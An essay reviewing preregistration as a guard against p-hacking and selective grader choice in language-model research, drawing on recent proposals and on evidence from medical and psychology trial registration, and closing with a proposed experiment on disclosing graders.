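Preregistration usually works because the data do not exist when the researcher commits to a plan. But researchers can run a released language model as often as they like before committing. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose that researchers settle their procedure on current models and register it, together with a rule for which future models qualify. The first qualifying model released afterwards provides the result that counts.

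Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which there was no real effect to find. In one, a model decided whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. They counted a false effect if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and checked whether a combination that produced a false effect on one model also produced one on the next.

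| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable results that showed a false effect | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False effects that disappeared on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| False effects that recurred | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

The first row, counted from their published results, helps to interpret the others. On the food diaries, a combination that had already worked once worked again 27% of the time, compared with 24% for any combination on any model. The earlier search therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is what preregistration should achieve. The search still helped somewhat on the peer reviews, where the corresponding rates were 26% and 12%. Four of the six repeat successes came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once, a format that misled several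 models in succession.

Most of these false effects were small, and many were probably noise. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two of the 184 results reach that. The protocol could do worse against a strong and consistent bias, such as a grader's leniency, because that might carry over to the next model, while noise seldom does.

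Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced false effects on the previous model, and one of them did so again on Grok 4.20. In further checks, at least 60% of false effects disappeared even when a researcher deliberately registered the most promising combination. Real effects that the team added to the diary data were about as easy to detect on the next model as in a repeat on the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model.

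A tester could use the same method for grading, by registering the grading prompt and using it with the next suitable model to be released. The error audit would have to wait until that release. The method also offers little protection against model developers, who can try a new model before releasing it. The study followed fixed combinations from one model to the next and didn't test whether people who preregister report their results more honestly.

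*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices researchers can make when running behavioural experiments on language models, from which model to use to how to treat refusals. To show how these choices affect results, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 reasonable set-ups, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

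Under Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers commit to the grader's version and prompt, and to a procedure for handling disagreements and refusals. They also disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried before registering. If they plan to test several models, they must name them all beforehand and report every result.

Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. Code reproduces only the version the researcher chose and leaves reviewers to guess at the rest, which answers the objection that publishing the code is enough. The hardest objection to answer is that a researcher can try many versions first and then preregister the best one. The pilot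 history, a written record of those earlier trials, is meant to prevent this. A dishonest researcher can falsify it, although having to put the lie in writing makes it riskier.

Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less exposed because their questions and metrics are fixed. That seems too optimistic, since GSM8K scores depend heavily on the extraction rule even though the questions are fixed.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for evaluations in general. At the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, the evaluators file a time-stamped plan that covers the methods and the analysis. At the end of the sixth, they file the final report and explain every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues point out that developers say very little in recent system cards about why they chose the reported benchmarks, or whether they ran others and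 left them out.

The protocol has two gaps for graders. First, evaluators may keep their plan private, so ordinary readers can't compare it with the report. Second, Carro and colleagues consider the protocol unsuitable for routine evaluations with well-established methods. Many benchmark runs look routine in this sense, but the tester still chooses the grader. The six worked examples don't show whether the protocol reduces selection, because five apply it to studies others had already completed and the sixth is hypothetical.

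The full schema behind Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, also covers preregistration. It has one item for a public plan, filed before the run, with hypotheses, methods and decision criteria, and another for the performance the tester expected. There is little evidence on how testers respond to such plans. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), six doctoral students tried a preregistration protocol on a prediction task, and five of them saw clear value in it. This is some evidence that the protocol is usable, but not that it reduces selective reporting.

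### The longer record in medicine and psychology

Medical journals have used both reporting checklists and public registration for decades, and the two have had different effects. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials. One item is allocation concealment, which means that the person enrolling patients can't foresee which treatment the next patient will get. A Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. In journals that endorsed CONSORT, 45% of trials described allocation concealment adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, significantly so on five. Few of the evaluations allowed for other differences between the journals, so endorsement may not explain all of the improvement.

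Fuller reports did not stop researchers from switching outcomes, which means replacing a planned outcome with a more favourable one. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against its registry entry or protocol. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which requires researchers to declare any change of outcome. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correction. On average, the trials reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes correctly and added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them. The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

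COMPare is the closest parallel to a rule about naming graders. The journals had adopted a disclosure rule but did not enforce it, and most researchers broke it in some way. Goldacre and colleagues could detect this only because the researchers' plans were on record. Most language model evaluations have no plan on record, so no one can check them this way.

Registration may have had a larger effect than checklists. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published after 2000, when registration became standard. Standards of care and trial methods also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

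In a registered report, a strong form of preregistration, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of 71 registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

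The evidence on preregistration without a journal's commitment to publish is mixed. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a median effect size of r = 0.16 in preregistered studies and r = 0.36 in others. But van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found that the preregistered ones had larger samples but not fewer positive results or smaller effects.

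Registered reports remove the reward for a good result, while ordinary preregistration only makes departures from the plan easier to notice. For language models, the equivalent of a registered report would be a leaderboard or conference that approves the grader and the rest of the pipeline beforehand, then publishes the result whatever the score. Third-party testers could work this way now, but a developer launching a product has stronger reasons to refuse.

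### Checklists and fixed tools in machine learning

In 2019, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy that encouraged researchers to submit their code. According to Pineau and colleagues (2021), the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half the year before to about three-quarters. But nobody measured whether the results in those papers were less selectively reported. Thomas and colleagues think checklists have limited effect because they rely entirely on self-reporting. Researchers could also leave a longer checklist unanswered, since results are often published without even basic settings.

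SacreBLEU, the program for scoring machine translation, removes a choice instead of asking researchers to disclose it, but low uptake limited its effect. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* covers 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020 and concludes that tools for standardised scores were still far from widely adopted. Researchers who did use SacreBLEU could still choose among test sets, language pairs and other measures.

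A fixed grader would stop testers who used it from picking whichever grader gave the best results on a benchmark, but they could still choose which benchmarks to report. The grader would also need replacing whenever its developer withdrew the model.

### An experiment on grader disclosure

There appears to be no controlled test of whether disclosing graders reduces selection. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit teams of testers and give each team the stored answers of a different model, access to the same ten graders through a logged platform, and a bonus that rises with the score the team reports. They would assign the teams at random to one of four rules:

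- no disclosure
- name the grader used
- list every grader tried, with its score
- name the grader before seeing any marks

People would label all the answers beforehand, so the researchers would know each model's true score. The main outcome would be the reported score minus the true one. The researchers would use the platform's log to measure separately how complete each disclosure was, so they could distinguish better reporting from less selection. If naming the grader used has no effect on selection, the first two groups should inflate their scores equally.

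The study could be small if selection is common. Suppose reported scores differ from the true ones with a standard deviation of 3 points, and every team without a binding rule gains 2.5 points by picking the best of five graders. About 23 teams per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two groups. If only half of those teams did this, the average gain would be 1.25 points and the study would need about 90 teams per group.

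Paid volunteers may behave differently from developers with a product to sell. A conference could test behaviour in real submissions by randomly assigning each one to one of two checklists, one asking for the grader used and the other for every grader tried. The organisers would run a standard set of graders on each paper's stored answers and record where the published grader ranks among them by the score it gives the paper's own model. If the second checklist reduces selection, the published graders in that group should rank lower on average. Researchers may have other reasons to prefer a generous grader, such as its price, but these would affect both groups alike.
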